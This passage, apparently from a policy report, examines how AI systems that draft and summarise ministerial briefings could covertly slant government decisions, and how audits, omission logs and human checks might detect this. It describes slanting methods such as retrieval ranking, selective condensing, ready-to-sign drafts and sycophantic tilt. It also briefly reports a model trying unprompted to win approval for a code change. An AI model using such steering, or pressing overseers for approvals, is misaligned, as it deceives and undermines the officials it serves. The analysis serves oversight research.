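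Liu and colleagues come closer, because following bad advice cost their quiz takers money. But the sums were small and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. Nobody has yet compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to do something that seriously harms them. The debaters and canvassers also worked alone, so nobody has tested AI against teams.

Defenders of the forecast could also point out that the slowed-down AI only tied with the coached debaters. This fits the idea that skilled people are near a limit on persuasion, and that AI wins by writing more and faster. But AI would still have that advantage in practice, because no ministry will make its system wait 92 seconds before each reply.

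The condition about self-interest also protects institutions less than it seems to, because it depends on people seeing that what they are asked to do would hurt them. The quiz takers who lost money thought they were choosing the right answer, and a minister who renews the contract after forty-eight slanted briefings would also think that was the right choice.

The prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting still narrowly stands, but it looks weaker than it did a year ago. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from that summer, a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professional forecasters. Officials now have a good reason to trust an AI system's estimate of how long a tender would take, but that trust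 would also help anyone who wanted to slant the estimate.

### Officials have staff and something to lose

Most participants in the AI experiments were paid volunteers recruited online. They had no staff to check claims and would never have to defend their new opinion in parliament. Officials can consult colleagues, who can refuse to go along. In July 2026, for example, a model tried, unprompted, to win approval for a code change, and people stopped it.

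Experiments give little reason to think politicians are naturally harder to influence than other people. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as other people. They were more attached to whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo, and the framing of a choice strongly affected the risks they would take. The ministry's options page, which always starts with renewing the existing contract, could influence politicians through both tendencies.

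Strong convictions make politicians resist some evidence, including good evidence. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information that fitted or contradicted their existing attitudes. Those attitudes biased their interpretations, and more evidence increased the bias. A minister who firmly believes in open tenders might therefore dismiss a briefing full of facts in favour of renewing a contract. He might also dismiss an auditor's proof that a briefing was slanted, if the proof pointed to a conclusion he disliked.

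None of these studies put officials in front of a persuasive AI system, with their usual staff and papers, and measured what they decided.

### Hearing the other side

Most people in the AI experiments heard from only one persuader, but a minister may also hear from a rival bidder or the opposition. Earlier research suggests that hearing from more than one side matters a great deal.

Much of that research concerns framing, in which a message changes opinions by stressing one consideration over another. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2004 study by the political scientist James Druckman, who found that hearing both sides limits framing effects and often eliminates them. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman gave adults and students different mixes of arguments about controlling urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be free to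 hold a rally. Competing arguments changed the effects of framing but didn't eliminate them, and the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people encountered it.

That last result supports the sceptics. If it holds for ministers, one good argument from the rival bidder could outweigh dozens of briefings that repeat a weak one. But the rival never sees the briefings, so it may not know which argument to answer.

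In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the models more persuasive helped non-expert judges find the truth. The models could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations, which gave the judges the kind of verifiable evidence that matters in economists' models of opposed parties.

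This is some of the best experimental evidence for the sceptics' faith in adversarial process. To get the same benefit, the ministry would need a second system that had access to the same files and was instructed to argue for a tender. The judges also knew from the start that there was a dispute and that one side was wrong, whereas the minister may not.

### From an opinion to a signature

A shift in opinion changes a decision only if it is large enough to move someone from one side to the other. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But a minister who has been persuaded to renew a contract may still hold a tender because lawyers insist on one.

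Some experiments have measured actions as well as opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. The model pushed people towards a particular view about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers then asked them to state their beliefs and commit money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so findings about political opinions may not carry over to software contracts.

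Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. A ministry that scanned its briefings for manipulative language could therefore miss a system that was influencing people or flag one that was not.

The way these effects fade is less reassuring for a ministry than for an election, because a monthly briefing can keep renewing them until the minister signs. Suppose each briefing moves the minister 10 points towards renewal, and 40% of any shift survives to the following month, as in the 2025 experiment. Just after each briefing, the total shift approaches

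10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

Most of the shift in the minister's view happens in the first four briefings, and the other forty-four mainly keep it from fading. Nobody has tested whether persuasion accumulates like this over months. The quiz results suggest it would not if the minister kept noticing the system's mistakes.

### Questions on which nobody has a view yet

The finding that persuasion has minimal effects concerns opinions that people have already settled. Kalla and Broockman attribute it to party labels, competing messages and voters who already know the arguments. These conditions may all be absent when an official has to estimate how long a tender would delay the new patient-records system.

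A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an official treats his existing estimate as worth k messages and gives each new message equal weight. After one message, his estimate becomes

new estimate = (k × old estimate + message)/(k + 1)

If a voter's opinion of a candidate carries as much weight as 99 messages (k = 99), the next message moves the voter only 1% of the way towards its position. An official with no view (k = 0) adopts the briefing's position entirely.

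Suppose two officials read in the briefing that a tender would cause an eighteen-month delay, while the rival bidder tells them four months. One official has no prior view. The other has run three tenders, each with a six-month delay, and gives each of those tenders as much weight as the briefing's estimate or the bidder's.

| Official | After the briefing alone | After the briefing and the rival's estimate |
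|---|---|---|
| No previous view | 18 months | 11 months |
| Three past tenders | 9 months | 8 months |

The rival's estimate shifts the inexperienced official's view by seven months and the experienced official's by only one. A second source is therefore most valuable to the officials who know least, but they are also the least likely to notice that eighteen months is an odd figure and look for another.

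Real people don't average messages this neatly, but experiments have found a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

The most relevant experiment did not involve AI. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. One piece of information changed what governments did, but it was true, few mayors can have felt strongly about the question, and the policy was cheap and easy to reverse. A ten-year contract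 should attract more scrutiny, provided that the people reviewing it have sources other than the briefing.

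## When one AI system selects and summarises every source

A minister can have honest auditors, a free press and a determined rival bidder, and still learn little from them if one AI system selects and summarises what they all produce. Officials at the health ministry already use their AI system to search files and draft briefings. Suppose they also use it to condense audit reports, press coverage, bidders' letters and questions from parliament. The system is then a summarising layer, which retrieves, ranks and condenses material before a decision-maker sees it.

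This kind of capture doesn't require bribes like those Montesinos paid in Peru, because nobody has to silence the outside sources. Auditors can still notice that the briefings favour the incumbent and publish a report saying so. But a check must also make the institution respond, and the minister may see only half a sentence about that report in the next briefing.

### From the files to the minister's page

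Systems like the ministry's usually work in four steps, and an accurate summary can mislead at each of them.

Retrieval software turns the official's question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Suppose the question is about "system reliability". The incumbent's quarterly reports use that phrase on every page, while nurses in one region wrote that "the screen froze at handover again". The nurses' complaints may rank too low to be retrieved. The briefing can then accurately describe most of the retrieved reliability reports as favourable.

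The software ranks the retrieved documents and passes only the top few to the language model that writes the summary. If it passes ten, a regional evaluation ranked eleventh is left out, though the summary cites all ten of its sources correctly.

Condensing a source can leave out important facts. The audit office reports that outages fell from five days a year to four, and that one of the four closed an emergency department overnight. If an AI system condenses this to "Outages fell by 20%", the summary is true but omits the closure.

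**Drafting.** The system attaches a renewal letter ready to sign and notes that a tender would require further papers. This is also true, but the minister can renew in a minute, whereas choosing the tender starts weeks of work.

Small biases compound because later steps cannot restore a fact that an earlier step dropped. If a fact that helps the incumbent has a 90% chance of surviving each of four steps, it has a 66% chance of reaching the minister. A fact that helps the rival and has an 80% chance at each step has a 41% chance of reaching the minister. An official who examined any one step would see a difference of only 10 percentage points.

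In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu finds precedents in imperial China. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors thought the regular civil service too slow to carry military orders and used palace eunuchs instead. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They didn't always need to falsify them, because news of a famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign could no longer affect his decision.

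The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, which left more paperwork than one man could handle. The court came to rely on secretaries, who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but writing a different one meant working through the case again, so he usually approved the secretaries' draft.

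Niu compares the eunuchs with retrieval and ranking software, and the secretaries with AI systems that write drafts. Both arrangements, like the ministry's, began as ways to save time. Niu chose the cases to illustrate a mechanism, so they don't show how often rulers lost control this way. The eunuchs and secretaries also had their own ambitions, which an AI system may not have.

### Fewer recorded failures

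According to Niu, a summarising layer may also make failures harder to see from outside, because staff and software deal with complaints one at a time and none grows into a scandal that forces a minister to act.

Niu tested a version of this claim on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, with 80 yearly observations. Niu used the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, to check whether a failure had been recorded in each country and year. To measure how well each government provided services online, Niu used a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend.

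When a country's index score rose by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded AI failure the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. This result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only the six countries that had recorded failures in some years and none in others. The index had no clear relationship with the number of failures per inhabitant.

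Fewer failures may have been recorded because fewer occurred. A competent digital administration might find and fix its mistakes before they hurt anyone, and Niu concedes that the public record would look the same if the administration had hidden them. The index also measures services for the public, such as online tax forms, not whether ministers read AI summaries, and ten countries are too few to settle much.

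Niu argues that silence can be a bad sign and points to two scandals in highly digitised states. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically sent welfare recipients demands for debts that many did not owe. Robodebt is an awkward example, though, because it caused a public outcry within months of its full launch in 2016. The government could see the failure but did not correct it, and the scheme ran until 2019.

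Inspectors could test the two explanations by reopening a few hundred randomly chosen cases each year. If they found fewer errors as recorded failures fell, the administration would be getting safer, but if they found as many as before, it would only be recording fewer of its failures.

### Chatbots in three governments

Officials already use AI for most of these steps. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and that New Zealand has tested it to write first drafts of the notes that explain new laws.

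It is harder to find out how much ministers themselves rely on AI. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, looked for evidence in Germany, Switzerland and Britain for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements may be true in some narrow sense, but nobody outside can check what the chatbots told him.

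New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They were fairly harmless, and included which podcasts he might appear on. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". The Swiss government has its own chatbot, GovGPT, which runs on Meta's Llama model. Britain had Redbox, which summarised documents and drafted briefing notes for more than 5,000 officials at its peak. The British government stopped developing it after products such as Microsoft Copilot became widely available, so more departments may now use the same AI system.

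AlgorithmWatch also tested how AI models answered questions that officials might ask. In one test, a model drafted replies to emails from two politicians' offices asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. Both emails requested an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. The model wrote to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, but to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution. It gave both answers with "medium confidence".

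AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But Esken's email also described worries about market concentration and openly supported strong regulation, while Merz's described worries about the burden on companies. The model may have responded to these statements more than to the names. A cleaner test would change only the name. The distinction matters little to the ministry, because an official who mentions that the minister is worried about delays could change the verdict in the same way.

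Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would argue this. Doubting the attribution is reasonable, but many people would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded a former opponent. If a hospital that had always praised the incumbent criticised it, the criticism would be especially strong evidence, but a system that responded this way would rate the hospital's evaluation lower.

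These were small experiments, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't claim to have measured how often such reversals happen. In other cases, similar changes had no such effect, or the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular assumption. The tests show that an apparently neutral question can produce a slanted assessment, which is a good reason to follow AlgorithmWatch's advice and phrase the question in several ways.

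### Telling ministers what they want to hear

According to an ancient Chinese history, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him and others said it was a deer. He later had the honest ones prosecuted, and the rest came to fear him. Niu compares this to AI models trained on people's ratings, which may learn to agree with users if raters prefer agreement. The parallel is loose, because Zhao Gao was testing who would obey him and raters have no such aim.

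*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that knows more than the person it advises. The adviser aims both to be accurate and to make that person feel well off, so it tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe.

Suppose a tender is equally likely to cause a short delay or a long one. The minister would prefer to hear that the delay is long, because that would justify renewal. The system always reports a long delay correctly, but it reports a short delay as long half the time.

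- A naive minister believes every report. In a quarter of all cases, this minister expects a long delay when the true one is short.
- A sophisticated minister knows about the tilt. On hearing "long", this minister works out that the chance of a long delay is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

The sophisticated minister is right on average but still cannot tell the true warnings from the false ones. An honest system would have removed all doubt. Egorov and Sonin reach the same general conclusion, that people who expect the tilt can filter out its predictable part but learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can make the adviser's messages worse, even as it helps people interpret them.

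In the model, better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. The tilt does the most harm when people want to believe something other than what they already believe. A minister who wants renewal but suspects a tender would be better is therefore at greater risk than one who wants renewal and expects it to be best.

The ministry could measure the tilt in its system's advice by asking the same question on behalf of invented ministers, varying their stated preferences separately from their existing beliefs. Egorov and Sonin show that this can reveal how strongly the advice depends on the facts, even though nobody can change the facts.

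Flattery like this doesn't by itself serve anyone else's goal. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) warns that AI could amplify leaders' own biases and give them the authority of objective analysis. A minister who favoured a tender would get briefings that favoured a tender, and the slant would reverse under a minister with the opposite view. Someone covertly steering the ministry would need the slant to stay the same under both. Officials could therefore tell flattery from covert steering by checking whether the slant changed when the minister did. A supplier could still exploit flattery, for example by filling its reports with warnings about delay once it learned that the minister feared delay.

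Flattering advice may also do less damage than its content suggests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to make choices with or without an AI chat. The AI's arguments measurably favoured what each person already leaned toward, yet on average the chats made choices less polarised. They significantly reduced polarisation in 10 of 30 tasks and increased it in only one. Perhaps even a flattering adviser mentions considerations people hadn't thought of.

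### Checking the summaries

Sceptics reply that the originals still exist, so officials can open them, check a sample of the summaries, and talk to people who have read other sources.

The British government, for example, has a tool called Consult that helps officials sort the public's comments on proposals. It uses a language model to propose a list of common themes, which policy staff can edit, and then labels every comment with the themes it mentions. A dashboard counts the themes and lets officials read the original comments.

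The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes the use of Consult, an AI tool, in a 2025 review of the water industry. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Staff also read the stakeholders' responses themselves. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one specific group.

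A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with each missed or wrongly added theme. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. In an early trial described in DSIT's *Consult*, the science ministry's official record of the tool, human labellers also made clerical mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases, by skipping responses, misplacing labels or breaking the instructions.

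Human checks on an AI system's output may be weaker than they look. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked the labels that Consult, an AI tool, had given to responses to a consultation about disability benefits. In the main phase they left the labels unchanged for 73% of responses, and the median check took 19 seconds. Reviewers saw Consult's labels before deciding, which may have influenced them.

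The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives an idea of how much this matters, because the department tested a similar tool both ways.

| Tool | Compared with | F1 score for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transport tool | People who had not seen its labels | 0.75 |
| Transport tool | People who had reviewed its labels | 0.93 |
| Consult | People who had reviewed its labels | 0.82 |

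The transport tool found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently, but 90% of the themes on lists that people had made by editing the tool's lists. The department acknowledges the risk of "anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. But the two tests used mostly different questions, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

When the benefits reviewers changed Consult's labels, they added almost three times as many as they removed. Judged against the reviewers' labels, Consult mostly erred by leaving things out, as the health ministry's briefings do. But these errors hardly changed which themes were most common, and the reviewers found a suitable theme for all but 4.5% of responses, so Consult seems to be a good way to learn what most people said.

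The minister's briefings are harder to check than Consult's output. Consult labels every response, so none can be left out for ranking eleventh. Its reviewers only have to decide whether a reply mentions a theme, whereas checking a briefing means judging how outages were weighed against costs and delays. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that language models' outputs are hard to test, especially when public bodies have no collection of well-answered questions to compare them with. The health ministry has no collection of good briefings to use for comparison either.

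Random sampling also works better for common problems than for rare ones. If 5% of invoices are false, a sample of 60 will very probably include a false one. But if the ministry's files hold 400 documents and only the regional evaluation contains the decisive evidence, a sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including it. The transport tool partly addresses this by searching for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter for policy. That search relies on the same AI, so it may miss what the summary missed.

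Reading the raw material can reveal things that no summary would. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping. Almost all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials noticed that these responses came at high frequency from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording, and removed them before the analysis. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. An accurate count that included the bots would have shown about 19% support. A more careful campaign that varied its wording and addresses may be harder to detect.

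### People who read something else

The people who sent the documents are well placed to notice what a summary leaves out. The region that evaluated the two suppliers would probably object if it saw a briefing that ignored its work, but ministerial briefings are normally confidential, so it never finds out. Publishing a list of the evidence behind each major decision would let anyone who had sent something check whether it was included, even if the briefings stayed secret.

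Niu proposes that the system keep a record of what it left out. For each important summary, it would list the documents it used, those it retrieved but ranked too low to include, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each exclusion. An auditor could then search forty-eight months of records for patterns, such as ranking evaluations lower when they favour the rival.

This would catch the regional evaluation in eleventh place, but not the nurses' complaints, which the search never retrieved. To catch those, the ministry would also need a register of everything it had received, kept by software that doesn't help write the briefings. Someone would need time to compare the two lists and read the documents that appear only in the register. A second vendor's system could do some of this work if it doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first.

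Under the Qing dynasty, China's Kangxi emperor let selected officials bypass his secretaries and write to him privately. His son Yongzheng, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, greatly expanded the practice. Officials sent these reports in locked boxes, and the emperor opened them and wrote his replies himself. Yongzheng could compare what different officials told him about the same province without relying on anyone's summary, but he had to read dozens of reports a day.

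A health minister could manage with far less reading. If the country has twenty health regions, the minister could phone the head of a different one each month, ask what the region had learned about the two suppliers, and check whether the briefing includes it. The calls would cover every region in twenty months, more than two years before the contract decision.

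## Cost pressure on human checking

A minister can phone one health region a month at almost no cost. Most other checks take staff time, because an official has to compare a briefing with the files or an auditor has to read forty evaluations. One of the two main rebuttals to the sceptics is that institutions will stop paying for this work. Checks cost money every year and usually produce no visible benefit, so a department short of money or time can cut them and see no harm for years.

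### When a document is worth checking

Suppose that checking one document costs c, that the check finds a slant with probability d if there is one, and that finding it averts a loss L. If a share p of documents is slanted, the average check averts a loss of p × d × L. Checking therefore pays only if pdL is greater than c, or

p > c/(dL)

An official who spends half a day comparing a document with the files might cost £200 and find half of the slants. If each discovery saves £100,000, checking breaks even when one document in 250 is slanted (200/(0.5 × 100,000) = 0.4%).

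Now suppose someone slants only one document in 500. An office that handles 10,000 documents a year would spend £2 million to check them all and would save £1 million. It would do better not to check, although the slanting costs it £2 million a year.

Even a check that pays for itself can look like a waste of money. At a slanting rate of 0.4%, an official who checks 250 documents a year costs £50,000 and saves £50,000 on average, but has a 61% chance of finding nothing in a given year. An office that abolishes the post also loses its only way to estimate the slanting rate, so it is unlikely to learn whether the cut was a mistake.

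AI could change this a great deal by making checks cheaper. The table shows how far the threshold falls and what could raise it again.

| Who checks | Cost per document | Chance of finding a slant | Share of slanted documents above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official | £200 | 50% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| An independent AI system | £2 | 50% | 0.004% (1 in 25,000) |
| The same system, if an official must follow up false alarms on 10% of documents | £22 | 50% | 0.044% (about 1 in 2,300) |
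| An AI system that misses nearly everything the first one hides | £2 | 0.5% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |

The office could use an independent AI system to check all 10,000 documents for £20,000 and still save £1 million. But the check would add very little if that system had the same blind spots as the one that wrote the documents.

The loss L is also open to argument. If hospitals and patients bear nine tenths of it and the ministry counts only its own share, the ministry's threshold for an official's check rises from 0.4% to 4%. But covert steering has to be repeated, so one discovery can expose a whole campaign. Suppose an official compares a random 5% of the ministry's briefings with the files and again finds half of the slants in them. The chance of at least one discovery in forty-eight slanted briefings is 1 − 0.975^48, or about 70%, and the ministry pays for only two or three checks. Even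 at £5,000 each, these would cost very little compared with a ten-year contract.

Human checking can therefore still be worth its cost if an office checks a sample of documents and always checks those behind the largest decisions. By the same arithmetic, an office that judges each check by what it found last year will do too little of both.

### Fewer people to check

The United States recently made large cuts to its government staff. According to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026), 348,219 people left federal jobs in 2025 and 116,912 started one, a net loss of about 231,000. Rowland (2026), in *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*, reports that a government watchdog put the net loss a little higher, at nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%.

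Many of the people who left had jobs that involved checking. Pew Research Center found that accounting and budget staff fell by 17.3%. The government also lost 6,608 general attorneys and 2,177 people in compliance inspection and support. The Securities and Exchange Commission shrank by 18%, and the General Services Administration, which buys AI systems for other agencies, shrank by 22.7%. But the number of investigators as a group held steady, largely because agencies hired for border patrol, customs and general enforcement.

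Few of the employees who left have been replaced. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported an analysis of programs that encouraged staff to resign. The government's personnel office disputed the findings and said the same analysis showed that around 85% of those who left had not been replaced.

These figures measure the number of people rather than the number of checks, and nobody has shown how many errors now get through as a result. Cost pressure doesn't fully explain the cuts, since a government can evidently lose many of its checkers for political reasons without saving much money. The administration wanted a smaller government and called the existing one bloated, but a Reuters analysis in KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade* found that spending on federal salaries was 3%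 higher than in the same period under President Biden.

Congress reduced its own capacity to check much earlier, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. The office, founded in 1972, gave members independent advice on science and technology. It had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. The Republican majority that took over in 1995 had promised to shrink Congress as well as the executive. Critics said that the office's reports came too late to be useful. They also said that universities and other agencies could do the same work, an objection to duplication that Landau had attacked in 1969.

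In the same year, the House of Representatives cut its committee staff by about a third. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, shrank from more than 5,000 employees in the early 1990s to about 3,300 by the end of the decade. Both staffs have stayed well below their earlier size, although the audit agency set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does part of the closed office's job.

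Meanwhile, AI has given some of the remaining staff more to check. Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' proposals into legal text. Realtid's *Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* reports that the office received 72% more requests in 2025 than in 2023. If the number of lawyers had stayed the same, they would have had about 42% less time for each request.

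Members' offices and outside groups increasingly send the lawyers bills drafted by ChatGPT or Claude. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, fixing these drafts can take the lawyers longer than writing the bills from scratch. For example, a draft may define "state" as only the fifty states, excluding Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. A lawyer still has to notice such omissions, even though an assistant can produce the draft in minutes.

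### Federal rules in thirty days

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that they did not need perfect or even very good rules, only "good enough" ones, according to notes of the meeting.

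According to the version republished by Undark (2026), Zerzan wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in thirty days and said a first draft should take no more than twenty minutes. Ascher (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that officials apparently believed AI could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation.

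Other agencies have similar plans. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. It also reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk initially led, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations.

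As drafting becomes faster and cheaper, human checking makes up a larger share of the total time and cost. Two weeks of careful review added about 4% to the time when a rule took a year to write, but they take up nearly half of a thirty-day schedule. In Britain, Consult's sorting for the water review cost £240, while the 22 hours of expert checks would have cost about £1,100 at an assumed £50 an hour. Stokel-Walker reports the British government's estimate that such tools could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. A finance ministry looking for further savings would naturally consider cutting the expert checks.

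Faster drafting could also leave officials more time for review. In the United States, the White House still reviews important rules, the public can comment on proposals, and courts can strike rules down. But agencies are automating parts of this process too. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

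Courts are probably the strongest of these checks, because American law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules. But Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned Stokel-Walker that errors in AI-written drafts are not always obvious, and somebody has to notice an error and sue before a judge can consider it. So far there is much more evidence about agencies' plans than about how good the resulting rules are.

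### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department wanted an independent check that the system worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$439,000 (US$290,000). Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, found defects in the system and poor links between its rules and the law.

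Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, came across a book in the report attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he told the Associated Press he knew at once that either an AI had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted the press, and the Australian Financial Review published the story in late August.

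Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under freedom of information law show the report's errors. The report cited two books by Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five different pages, and an article by another academic that nobody could find. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte used that article to support a design principle, although Carney had argued in it against excessive conditions on welfare. The report's summary of *Amato*, the 2019 court case in which the government conceded that a Robodebt demand was unlawful, also contained errors, including an invented quotation from the judge.

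The department found out on 22 August, when the journalist contacted it. Within hours a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. Deloitte apologised for what it called poorly transcribed citations. It then told the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told her own department this. She had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

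Rishniw demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. The department later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought the firm should refund the whole fee.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report, and the firm insisted that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. A new version that removed more than a dozen errors appeared on a Friday before a long weekend, as Region pointed out. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that another corrected version replaced it in February 2026.

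The case supports the rebuttal in one important way, because neither a large professional firm nor the department that paid it made sure that the books in the footnotes existed, although checking takes a few minutes per book. The letters show that both organisations relied on work that nobody had properly checked, but not that anyone had cut a checking stage to save money.

The errors came to light only because the department had published the report and Rudge, an outsider with no duty to read it, happened to know Crawford's work. Rudge found them within about seven weeks of the report's date, a newspaper published them, and the firm lost money. Sceptics can reply that the system worked, but the health ministry's briefings are confidential, so no outside expert will come across them by chance.

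### What a careless firm stands to lose

The sceptics' best answer to cost pressure is that firms can lose fees and future contracts for careless checking, officials can lose their jobs, and courts can punish people directly. In June 2026, 15min's *Estijoje teismas pirmą kartą skyrė baudas už dirbtinio intelekto išgalvotas nuorodas* reported that a court in Tallinn had fined several claimants for submitting academic references that an AI had invented.

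The Deloitte refund gives a rough idea of how strong this incentive is. Suppose checking every citation would have cost A$10,000. If Deloitte cared only about the A$97,587 refund, the check would have been worth doing as long as the chance of someone noticing the errors was above about 10%. The chance is surely higher than that for invented books in a published report. Bad publicity and the risk to other government contracts would make the check worthwhile even if the chance were much lower.

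The chance of detection matters at least as much for hidden slant. If Deloitte had cited only real sources but chosen them to favour one conclusion, and outsiders had a 1% chance of proving it, the expected refund would be about A$976, too little to justify a check costing A$10,000. The department would have to raise the penalty to A$1 million, more than twice the value of the contract, to give the firm as much reason to look for slant as it has to look for invented books.

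### Estonia's accidental tax break

AI can also raise the chance of detection by letting outsiders check documents they would never have had time to read. People often cite the case of an Estonian gambling tax as an example, although they tend to exaggerate AI's role.

In December 2025, Estonia's parliament passed a law to lower the tax on online gambling gradually from 6% to 4%. For 2026, the law set a 5.5% rate on "skill games" but did not mention games of chance, so online casinos owed nothing from January. In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, Tanel Tein, a lawmaker who had led work on the bill, attributes the mistake to an unnecessary comment from the finance ministry in September. A correction in November removed the faulty wording, but the version parliament approved included it again.

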